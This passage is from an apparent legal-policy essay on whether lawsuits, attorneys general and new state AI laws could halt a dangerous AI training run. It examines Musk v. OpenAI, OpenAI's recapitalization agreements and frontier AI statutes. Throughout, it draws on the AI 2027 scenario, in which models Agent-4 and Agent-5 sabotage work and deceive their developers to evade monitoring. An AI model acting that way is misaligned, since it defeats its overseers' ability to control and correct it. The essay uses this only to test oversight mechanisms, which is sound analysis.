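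Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others. He left its board in February 2018 and gave it about $38 million in all. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors. It then moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property to the subsidiary, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, reprinted by FindLaw. Musk says Altman and Brockman accepted his donations on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a charity.

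### The timetable

Musk first sued in a California state court. He withdrew that case in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court in Oakland that August. In November he added Microsoft as a defendant and his own company xAI as a plaintiff, and asked for a preliminary injunction.

| Date | Event | Days since first suit | Days since federal complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Musk sues in state court | 0 | – |
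| 5 August 2024 | He sues in federal court | 158 | 0 |
| 29 November 2024 | He requests a preliminary injunction | 274 | 116 |
| 4 March 2025 | The judge refuses it and offers an early trial | 369 | 211 |
| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI completes its recapitalization | 607 | 449 |
| 15 January 2026 | The judge sends the case to trial | 686 | 528 |
| 27 April 2026 | The trial begins | 788 | 630 |
| 18 May 2026 | The jury finds the claims too late, and the judge dismisses them | 809 | 651 |

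The recapitalization turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. Musk had asked the judge to prevent this kind of change, and OpenAI finished it 181 days before the trial.

Musk waited 95 days for a ruling on his request for an order. If a plaintiff in *AI 2027* asked for an order on 1 October, the first possible day after the leak, and waited as long, the ruling would come on 4 January, probably too late to matter.

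### Four requests for an injunction

At a hearing on 4 February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers criticised the filings by Musk's lawyers as vague and broad, but said that "something is going to trial in this case", as Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025) reported. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she noted that the plaintiffs wanted, before trial and on thin evidence, the same result they hoped to win at the end of the case. A request to halt a training run would invite the same objection.

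Musk's side made four requests, the first of which concerned investors. xAI claimed that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund competitors, which it called an illegal boycott under antitrust law. Its main evidence was three newspaper articles, which Gonzalez Rogers gave little weight because they were hearsay (second-hand statements offered as proof of what they describe). Judges can consider hearsay at this stage, but xAI had no sworn statement from any investor. Altman swore that OpenAI had only warned certain investors that they would lose access to its confidential information if they took an active stake in a competitor. xAI had also raised more than $11 billion, so its claim of irreparable harm was weak. A plaintiff in *AI 2027* whose only evidence was the *New York Times* article might have the same problem with hearsay.

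Musk's second request was that the court ban overlaps between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft. The two people concerned had left OpenAI's board in March 2023 and July 2024, before Musk raised the issue in court. A defendant usually can't escape a lawsuit by stopping the disputed conduct after the plaintiff files. But if the conduct ended before the filing, the plaintiff needs evidence that it is likely to resume, and Musk's side had none. A lab that paused a dangerous project just before being sued could also argue that the plaintiff needs evidence the project is likely to resume.

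Musk's third request, which concerned the central dispute, was to stop OpenAI from taking any step towards becoming a for-profit company or transferring major assets. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for a particular public purpose. He had emails in which the founders discussed their charitable aims, and in one from September 2017 he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But there was no gift agreement, and other evidence suggested that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. Gonzalez Rogers called his chance of success "a toss-up", which was not enough to justify a preliminary injunction.

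She was much more sympathetic to Musk on the rest of the *Winter* test. If a trust existed, she wrote, the public interest and the balance of hardships would both favour him. She also agreed that using public money, in the form of tax deductions, to fund a charity's conversion into a business does irreparable harm. But six days after the hearing, Musk and a group of investors had offered to buy OpenAI's assets for $97.4 billion, and she remarked that the offer undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

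The fourth request was to stop OpenAI from doing business with companies in which any defendant had a significant financial interest. California reserves that kind of claim for the attorney general, a charity's current directors, officers and members, and anyone the attorney general authorises. Musk and his fellow plaintiff Shivon Zilis had left OpenAI's board, and the attorney general had not replied to their request for authorisation.

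Federal judges in California can also use a sliding scale, somewhat like the one Ginsburg defended in her *Winter* dissent. If a plaintiff raises serious legal questions and the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favour, it doesn't have to show that it will probably win, but it must still show that irreparable harm is likely. Gonzalez Rogers described this rule but did not explain why Musk's third request failed it, even though a toss-up sounds like a serious question. Her reason may be that the hardships favoured Musk only if the trust existed, which was the point in doubt. Former employees who feared a catastrophe would have a better argument, because the harm they feared would be just as bad whichever legal claim they used.

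The judge offered Musk a trial in autumn 2025 on the charity claim, and possibly on related contract claims, if the parties put the rest of the case on hold. Otherwise, she did not expect the full case to be ready until 2027 or 2028. The trial began 419 days after the offer.

### The trial

OpenAI tried to end the case without a trial, arguing among other things that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust. In California, only the attorney general could do so until 1964, when the state's supreme court extended the right to people with a special interest in the trust. Gonzalez Rogers held that donors like Musk qualify. Judges in other cases don't have to follow her ruling, but early donors to an AI nonprofit can cite it to argue that they have the right to sue.

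On 15 January 2026 the judge sent Musk's claims of fraud, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment to trial, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by April only the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims against OpenAI remained. A jury would first give an advisory verdict, which would not bind the judge. She would decide on any remedies in a second phase.

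Musk wanted the judge to undo the recapitalization and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to hand over their alleged gains to OpenAI's nonprofit. Reports differ on the amount. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) puts it at up to $150 billion, SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) at up to $180 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* at about $130 billion.

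None of these drastic demands would have directly stopped OpenAI from training a model. New leaders might have made different decisions about safety, but they would have inherited the same models, data centres and competitors.

The jury heard little about the dangers of AI. Each side accused the other of neglecting safety, but Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from presenting evidence on it. When jurors asked about AI safety, she would not let the lawyers answer. She said there might one day be a federal trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial", according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). She reasoned that the claims concerned a charity's assets. A plaintiff who uses charity law or copyright to take a dangerous lab to court may therefore never get to discuss the danger.

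### The verdict and the appeal

The nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May and reached a unanimous verdict by 10:23. They were quick because the verdict form put the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, first, as The Ringer (2026) explains. They found that Musk had missed the deadline, so they did not have to answer the remaining questions. The same day, Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding and dismissed the claims, including the one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust.

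Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for the charitable trust claim, August 2022 for the unjust enrichment claim and November 2021 for a third claim. The first two dates are three and two years before the federal complaint. The third claim appears to be the one against Microsoft, which Musk did not add to the case until November 2024.

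The parties disputed when Musk knew, or should have known, what OpenAI was doing. He testified that he came to understand it in three phases, the last beginning around 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion. But Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote that Microsoft had essentially "captured" OpenAI. He had a reasonable reply, since there was no evidence that Altman had told him about the transfer of nearly all the nonprofit's assets, but it did not persuade the jury.

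A three-year limit would not block a challenge to a training run that began last month. It is more of a problem for claims about a lab's founding promises, because a lab can abandon those gradually. A plaintiff who sues at the first sign of change may lack the evidence for an injunction, but may miss the deadline by waiting for better evidence. Musk ran into both problems in the same case.

The court never decided whether Musk's donations had created a trust or whether OpenAI had breached it. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact.

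The status of Musk's appeal in late 2026 is unclear. International Business Times reported in July that his lawyers were pursuing it and that the Ninth Circuit might take it up in late 2026 or 2027, but the article gives no filing date. Its headline refers to a different appeal, in xAI's trade secrets case. Even if Musk won his own appeal, the case would probably go to another trial.

### Whether the lawsuit changed OpenAI's plans

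The best evidence that the suit mattered is that OpenAI changed its plans in May 2025. It had intended to free its for-profit business from the nonprofit board's control, but on 5 May, 62 days after Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Her order had given OpenAI reason to worry, because she found the main claim strong enough for an early trial and said that an unlawful conversion would harm the public. Twelve former employees had also filed a brief in April accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots.

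Musk's $97.4 billion takeover offer may also have added pressure. Piedmont Exedra suggested that it had probably made the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI's charitable assets, pay more attention to how much was at stake. The offer would make it awkward for them to approve a deal that valued those assets at much less. It was not part of the lawsuit, though, and Musk could have made it without suing.

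Investors seem to have taken the case seriously too. Wedbush Securities analyst Dan Ives said the verdict took "a worst-case scenario off the table". A company that needs to raise money has a reason to remove such a risk early, but OpenAI restructured before the trial and did not settle with Musk.

The strongest argument that the suit changed little is that OpenAI completed the recapitalization while Musk's claims were still pending and no judge had ruled that it was lawful. Musk evidently was not satisfied with the May announcement, since his lawyer said the same day that the case would continue. OpenAI was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial, and the verdict removed an obstacle to selling its shares to the public.

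The timing of the May announcement does not show whether Musk's lawsuit led to it, because the attorneys general were examining the restructuring at the same time and could attach conditions without first winning a trial. California's attorney general had declined to join the lawsuit in April, so OpenAI could not assume that beating Musk would satisfy the state. The lawsuit probably strengthened the argument for keeping the nonprofit in charge, and it forced OpenAI to disclose internal documents that the public would not otherwise have seen. But nothing in the timing suggests that it had an effect the attorneys general could not have produced without Musk. There is also no sign that the case delayed a model.

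## What state attorneys general can do: the OpenAI restructuring and after

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained written promises from OpenAI without suing it. They had leverage because OpenAI wanted assurance that neither would oppose the recapitalization. A lab doesn't need an attorney general's agreement to start a training run, so an attorney general who wanted to stop one would need some other legal power.

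### Powers that predate AI

Charity law gave the California and Delaware attorneys general their authority over OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state's agreement with OpenAI, cites a law that makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so both states supervise it.

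In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. Because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". As their legal representative, the attorney general would not have to show an injury of her own, unlike Walter Wagner, who lost his collider case on appeal because he could not show one.

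But charity law applies to only one of the leading labs, because no charity controls Google or Anthropic. Consumer protection law applies to all of them. California's Unfair Competition Law, which LASST and the four nonprofits also used, lets the attorney general sue without having lost money or property. A judge can order the company to stop an unlawful or deceptive practice and pay penalties. If a lab told customers that its models were under control while its own researchers believed otherwise, the attorney general could call that deceptive. The obvious remedy would be an order to stop making the claim, which a lab could obey without changing the model.

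Attorneys general can also investigate before they sue. California's can issue subpoenas that require a company to produce documents and its staff to answer questions, while a private plaintiff normally has to file a case and wait for discovery. A subpoena doesn't make the company stop what it is doing, and if the company refuses to comply, the office may have to go to court. But a subpoena could reveal a danger early. In *AI 2027*, one issued in September might have produced the alignment researchers' memo before the *New York Times* got it, if the attorney general had known to ask for it.

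### The review of OpenAI's plan

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to restructure. Under the proposal OpenAI published that December, a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would pursue charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have kept shares but lost control of the company, and the attorneys general would have lost most of their authority over it.

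OpenAI abandoned that plan on 5 May 2025, 208 days after Jennings started. The Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI did so after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. OpenAI also said at the time that it had decided after discussions with both offices, which supports the department's account even though the department has a reason to claim credit for a popular decision. OpenAI's statement is more direct evidence of the offices' influence than anything connecting the decision to Musk's lawsuit.

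The two sides spent another 176 days on the details. Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the deal. OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October, and the memorandum with Bonta's office is dated 27 October. Jennings announced the next day that she would not object. Her review had taken 384 days and California's about 18 months.

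A review at this pace is much too slow for the crisis in *AI 2027*. But nobody was treating this one as an emergency, and the delay hurt OpenAI more than it hurt the states, because OpenAI wanted to complete the deal and the attorneys general could keep it waiting. If they were trying to stop a training run, the lab would benefit from every extra week of talks.

California promised not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and left out no important facts. The attorney general also reserved all other rights. If OpenAI had misled Bonta's office, he could argue that the promise no longer applied. But reversing a finished restructuring would be difficult, especially after investors had bought shares in the new company.

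### What OpenAI agreed to

Under clause 8 of the memorandum, the directors of OpenAI's business may consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". If clause 8 bound OpenBrain's directors, they could not defend the continued use of Agent-4 by pointing to lost revenue. They could still defend the same decision by arguing that humanity would be worse off if a less careful lab won the race.

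The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has the power to act on those decisions. Clause 9 gives it an effective right of approval over what the business does about safety and security. Under clause 11 it can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the business's board but can attend its meetings, and receives everything the directors regularly see plus any additional safety information they get. Zico Kolter was chair when the deal closed.

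It is unclear whether clause 11 covers a model that OpenAI uses only internally. Halting a release would not affect a system like Agent-4. The committee could cite clause 9, under which it oversees safety practices in "model development" as well as deployment. OpenAI's managers could reply that "up to and including" makes halting a release the most drastic step available, and that stopping a training run goes further. The answer may depend on a September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners who opposed the original plan, describes the resolution as non-public.

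The memorandum lets the committee, not the attorney general, halt a release. If the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons, the attorney general could accuse the nonprofit's directors of breaching their duties to the charity. A judge would then decide whether the directors had acted disloyally, and those who had made an honest mistake would have a good defence.

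The attorney general also has to learn of a change in time to act on it. Clause 19 requires the nonprofit to give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain changes to the company's structure or location. Clause 11 creates a separate duty to warn the attorney general about material changes to the safety committee's authority.

| Event at OpenAI | Advance notice to California's attorney general |
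|---|---|
| Change of control of the business | 21 days |
| Change to the mission in the business's charter | 21 days |
| Charter amendment that ends the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors | 21 days |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | 21 days |
| Material change to the safety committee's authority | Required, but with no fixed period |
| Starting a training run | None |
| Using a new model inside the company | None |
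| Releasing a new model | None |

OpenAI would have to notify Bonta's office before moving its headquarters to Texas, but not before training a model that could automate the company's research.

The notice period could still matter if a crisis led to a change in ownership. A forced merger between labs would probably count as a change of control. The 21 days begin only when the nonprofit has supplied all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine the deal. Clause 19 doesn't give the attorney general a veto, but the office would have three weeks to prepare a lawsuit. A sale of data centres alone, like the one the president arranges in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, might avoid the notice requirement, because clause 19 doesn't list sales of material assets. Such sales do need the nonprofit's approval under clause 7.

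Regular meetings are the attorney general's best chance of hearing about a dangerous model. Clause 18 requires senior managers to be available every quarter, or more often if needed, and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board to be available twice a year. OpenAI must also supply "timely information about its operations". Quarterly meetings are about 90 days apart, so the whole period from the leak to the end of December in *AI 2027* could fall between two of them. After a newspaper report like the one in the story, the office could ask for an extra meeting at once, but from November Agent-5 might be misleading the managers too.

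If OpenAI broke one of these promises, the attorney general could sue in San Francisco Superior Court. Both sides accepted that court's jurisdiction in clause 24, so OpenAI would have trouble arguing that the case belonged elsewhere. The claim would be much less novel than those in the nonprofits' lawsuits, because judges often decide whether a party has broken a written agreement. An order to hold a meeting, hand over information or give proper notice would follow directly from the agreement's text.

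The agreement contains no promise that directly supports an order to halt training. The closest is clause 12, where OpenAI agrees to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" as it develops and deploys AI. A lawyer could argue that a reckless training run violates this promise. But OpenAI could point to almost any safety work as a "measure", and the clause sets no standard for how good that work must be.

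Delaware's terms are similar. The Delaware Department of Justice lists nonprofit control, the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the committee's power to halt releases, and advance notice of significant corporate governance changes. It also requires that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, hold no seat on the business's board. California obtained a commitment to keep both headquarters in the state, along with language about jobs and growth there. If OpenAI left California, Delaware would still supervise the nonprofit as long as it remained a Delaware corporation.

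Having two supervisors makes it harder for a lab to escape oversight through political influence. A governor or a large donor might persuade one attorney general to ignore a problem, but the other could still act.

### Arguments over the concessions

Four people signed Not For Private Gain's statement: Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018; Tyler Whitmer and Vivian Dong of LASST; and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. They count 20 concessions and call the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 proposal, but still think the restructuring is contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

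Hedley and his colleagues' most serious complaint is about the people who have to use these powers. When the deal closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the business. The nonprofit can dismiss the business's directors, but that power means little if its own directors would be dismissing themselves. The attorneys general required annual training on the directors' separate duties, but Hedley and his colleagues doubt that even conscientious directors could keep the two loyalties apart.

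Investors have some power over the directors too. Shareholders can remove directors of the business by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit received 26 per cent of the shares, so if votes match shareholdings, removing a director against its wishes would require the support of about 90 per cent of the remaining shares. That percentage would fall if OpenAI issued new shares to other investors.

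The nonprofit also has a financial reason to favour speed, because it will receive additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners worry that this could influence the safety committee when it decides whether to release a model. Clause 8 forbids such considerations, but an outsider would struggle to prove that a director had been thinking about the shares. The campaigners therefore want the attorneys general to insist that the committee record its reasoning in writing at the time of each important decision, which would also help a judge.

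The safety committee may be too small for its job. Its members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees, and Not For Private Gain calls for them to have full-time staff and outside experts. Without that support, the committee would depend on the company's own researchers for information. That might be enough to judge a finished model before release, but it would not help much if managers kept the researchers' concerns from the board.

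Other critics rejected the deal altogether. Public Citizen called it "impermissible" on the day OpenAI completed it. Public Citizen and LASST have since filed their own lawsuits, so both evidently thought they could not rely on the attorneys general alone.

Jennings defended the agreement as the product of a "long and intensive negotiation" that made safety a priority throughout the company. Both attorneys general said they would keep watching OpenAI. Bonta promised "a close eye," and Jennings said her office was "not shy" about going to court.

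This defence is stronger if the alternative was the December 2024 plan, which would have left shareholders as the only people able to enforce the company's public purpose. It is weaker if the attorneys general could have kept the old structure, under which the nonprofit managed the whole business. Not For Private Gain points out that the attorneys general now have narrower legal authority than they had under that structure. But their power then was largely passive, and they now have scheduled meetings and specific promises to enforce. In a crisis lasting a few months, the meetings may be more useful than the wider authority, because an official who already knows the company will need less time to understand what has gone wrong.

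### Penalties under the new AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for frontier AI, and their attorneys general can enforce them against every large lab they cover. But these laws provide mainly for fines. Two earlier versions would have let the attorney general ask a judge for an injunction.

| Law | Status | Does it expressly let the attorney general seek an injunction? | Maximum penalty |
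|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Yes | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 per cent |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Signed in December 2025, later amended | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
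| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Law firms' summaries mention only penalties | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's SB 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

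A lab that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million. In early 2026, Anthropic was taking in that much revenue about every 26 minutes. An attorney general might be able to seek penalties for several violations, but the total would still be small compared with the value of being first with a new model.

The lab also writes the framework and can change it quickly. It has 30 days to publish and explain a material change. Suppose OpenBrain's framework prohibited using a model that showed signs of sabotage. OpenBrain could delete that rule in early October and publish the change after the committee's vote. The attorney general could argue that the old rule applied when the danger appeared, or that the company's earlier public statements had become misleading, but either violation would lead only to another fine.

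California's attorney general might seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law by arguing that a lab that violates SB 53 is engaging in an unlawful business practice. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, which supports this argument. The lab would reply that legislators chose fines for SB 53 and knew how to authorize injunctions, since they had done so in SB 1047. Even if the attorney general won, the judge would probably order the lab to follow its framework or file the missing report, and could order a halt to training only if the framework had promised one.

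*SB 1047* would have given the attorney general a much better case. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. It would also have barred them from using such a model for anything other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. The attorney general could have asked for an injunction on that ground, and the order would have matched the legal duty. The plaintiffs in *Winter* had difficulty because the two did not match. "Unreasonable risk" is also easier to prove than likely harm, since a five per cent chance of catastrophe is plainly an unreasonable risk even though the catastrophe is unlikely. A judge might still have wanted evidence of likely harm before granting an emergency order.

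The bill's ban had its own gap, since it did not apply to a developer using a model only for training or reasonable evaluation. OpenBrain would have claimed that its daily updates, and its models' work on their successors, were all training. The attorney general would have replied that Agent-4 was doing research for the company, and a judge would have had to decide under pressure which uses counted as training.

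*SB 1047* would also have made a shutdown easier to carry out by requiring companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run a model. An order to the cluster's operator could then have worked even if the lab resisted. The penalties were also larger, at least for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, the first fine could have reached $100 million and later ones $300 million.

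Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed *SB 1047*, but New York briefly adopted some of the same ideas. Its governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The first version authorised injunctions and fines of up to $30 million (summary on JD Supra). The amendment cut the fines by 90% to bring them closer to California's (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). In the amended text, the section on the attorney general's powers no longer mentions injunctions (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

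The amended RAISE Act's one outright prohibition bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which gives details such as its owners, addresses and contacts. The fine is $1,000 a day, so a lab that operated from the leak in *AI 2027* to the end of December without a statement would owe at most $91,000. New York's attorney general also has an older power to seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly breaks the law, and the act leaves such remedies in place. But the lab could end that dispute by filing the statement.

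Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in July 2026. It has the same fines as New York's law, and only the attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It is the first American law to require large labs to hire independent auditors every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that neither the lab nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. An audit could give an attorney general independent evidence that a lab was ignoring its own rules. The audits start on 1 January 2028, one day after the assumed deadline for humans to keep control in *AI 2027*.

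### Reports and employees

The new laws may be more useful for finding out about a danger than for stopping it. All three require labs to report a "critical safety incident". Agent-4 closely fits one part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke the deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

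The states differ on when a lab must report an incident and to whom. California gives a lab 15 days after discovering the incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. OpenBrain could say it had discovered nothing yet, because its evidence was circumstantial. New York and Illinois give a lab 72 hours from when it learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so circumstantial evidence might be enough. New York labs report to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which must consider passing the reports on to the attorney general. Illinois labs report directly to both the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. In all three states, an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

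An employee can warn California's attorney general without waiting for the company. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. The researchers who wrote OpenBrain's memo would probably qualify. They could go to the attorney general in September, which would give the office up to a month more to act than it would have after the leak. This part of the law covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers.

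If the lab punished such an employee, a court could act quickly. The employee only has to show reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke the whistleblower rules, and the judge must then grant suitable temporary relief. The lab cannot get that order suspended while it appeals. These rules remove two of the main obstacles plaintiffs face under *Winter* and *Nken*, but only in retaliation cases. Legislators could write similar rules for an attorney general who has evidence that a lab has lost control of a model.

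A federal contract could weaken even the existing duties. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a lab and a federal agency. If OpenBrain's Pentagon contract required it to keep its test results secret, that term might override California's reporting rules without any action by Congress. New York's act has no such exception, although a lab could still argue that federal law takes priority.

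### Criminal investigations

An attorney general can open an investigation much faster than a court can decide a case. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, began a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University. AI Law Wiki's *Cases* calls it the first criminal investigation of an AI company. The investigation followed a death, as did the lawsuits over Character Technologies' chatbots and ChatGPT.

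A criminal investigation gives the state tools that a civil plaintiff lacks. With a judge's approval, investigators can search a company's offices and seize records before anyone can delete them. Executives who face possible prison sentences may also become more cautious, since they can't pass that penalty on to shareholders. But they may stop cooperating with everyone else too, as Levandowski did in Waymo's case. The company can also keep training its models during the investigation unless a judge orders otherwise.

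Delaware's attorney general has general power to prosecute state crimes, so the office that supervises OpenAI's nonprofit could also bring charges. Florida's attorney general, Uthmeier, lacks that general power and might need a local prosecutor for some charges. In either state, a prosecutor has to identify a crime. If AI agents break into another company's computers, the prosecutor may have to prove that someone at the lab intended it or knew about it.

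## What lawsuits reveal about decisions inside the labs

Investigators with a search warrant can seize a lab's records in a morning, but a civil plaintiff has to request them through discovery, and the lab's own lawyers first decide what to hand over. Discovery has still given the public sworn accounts of how OpenAI's leaders behaved, mostly years after the events.

### How a private document becomes public

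Once discovery opens in a federal case, each side can send the other written requests for documents. The other side has 30 days to respond, but it may respond mostly with objections and hand over the documents months later. Lawyers can also take depositions, in which they question a witness under oath before a court reporter, usually for no more than seven hours excluding breaks. If they want to question the company itself, it has to choose and prepare someone to speak for it.

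Discovery requests can extend beyond a company's own files. In the copyright cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, a judge ordered the production of some direct messages that employees had sent on the social network X, according to SDNY Blog.

A lab can withhold privileged documents, which are mainly confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. Copying a lawyer into an email does not make it privileged. A lab would have a better claim to privilege over a safety investigation that its lawyers had commissioned. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's alignment researchers write their memo without any lawyers, so a plaintiff could probably obtain it.

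The documents usually stay private at first. A protective order limits how each side can use the other's documents, and often only outside lawyers may read the most sensitive ones. A plaintiff who found an alarming memo usually could not give it to a newspaper. The memo would become public if someone filed it with a motion or showed it at trial. The lab could ask the judge to seal it, but the public has a presumptive right to see court records, and a judge needs stronger reasons to seal evidence that could decide the case than evidence from a discovery dispute.

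### What came out of Musk's case

In November 2024, Musk's lawyers filed emails between OpenAI's founders. These were his first important disclosures, and they did not depend on discovery because he already had copies. In one email from September 2017, Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, objected to a structure that could let Musk become a dictator by controlling advanced AI. *AI 2027*, published five months after the filing, cites these emails.

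Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made parts of Greg Brockman's private journal public. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* dates the key entry to November 2017, when the founders were assuring Musk that they still supported the nonprofit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes Brockman as writing that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", where "b-corp" means a public benefit corporation. Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited the journal in January 2026 when she sent Musk's fraud claim to trial, writing that a reader could take it to mean that Brockman intended to deceive Musk. The journal was still under seal, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), so the public first read parts of it in her ruling.

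| Evidence | Date of the events | Public by | Approximate gap | Days since Musk's federal complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' emails about control of OpenAI | September 2017 | November 2024 | 7 years | About 100 |
| Brockman's journal entry | November 2017 | 15 January 2026 | 8 years | 528 |
| Sutskever's deposition on the board crisis | November 2023 | 2 November 2025 | 2 years | 454 |
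| Murati's testimony about a safety review | By November 2023 | 6 May 2026 | 2½ years | 639 |

Much of the delay for the two oldest items comes from Musk waiting until 2024 to sue. But the evidence he could get only through discovery still took more than a year after his federal complaint to reach the public, far longer than the crisis in *AI 2027* lasts.

Sutskever's deposition on 1 October 2025 covered the five days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He testified that he had thought the board should dismiss Altman and had been considering it for at least a year. The day after the dismissal, the directors discussed a proposal to merge with Anthropic and let its leaders run the combined company.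 Sutskever opposed the merger but said the other directors were more supportive. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The deposition was public by 2 November, when *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Chelsea_Sun, 2025) described it.

The deposition also exposed weaknesses in the memo. Most of Sutskever's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he had not checked her claims with the other people involved. He called the board's process "rushed" and said he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. A leaked copy of the memo would have included the accusations but not these admissions.

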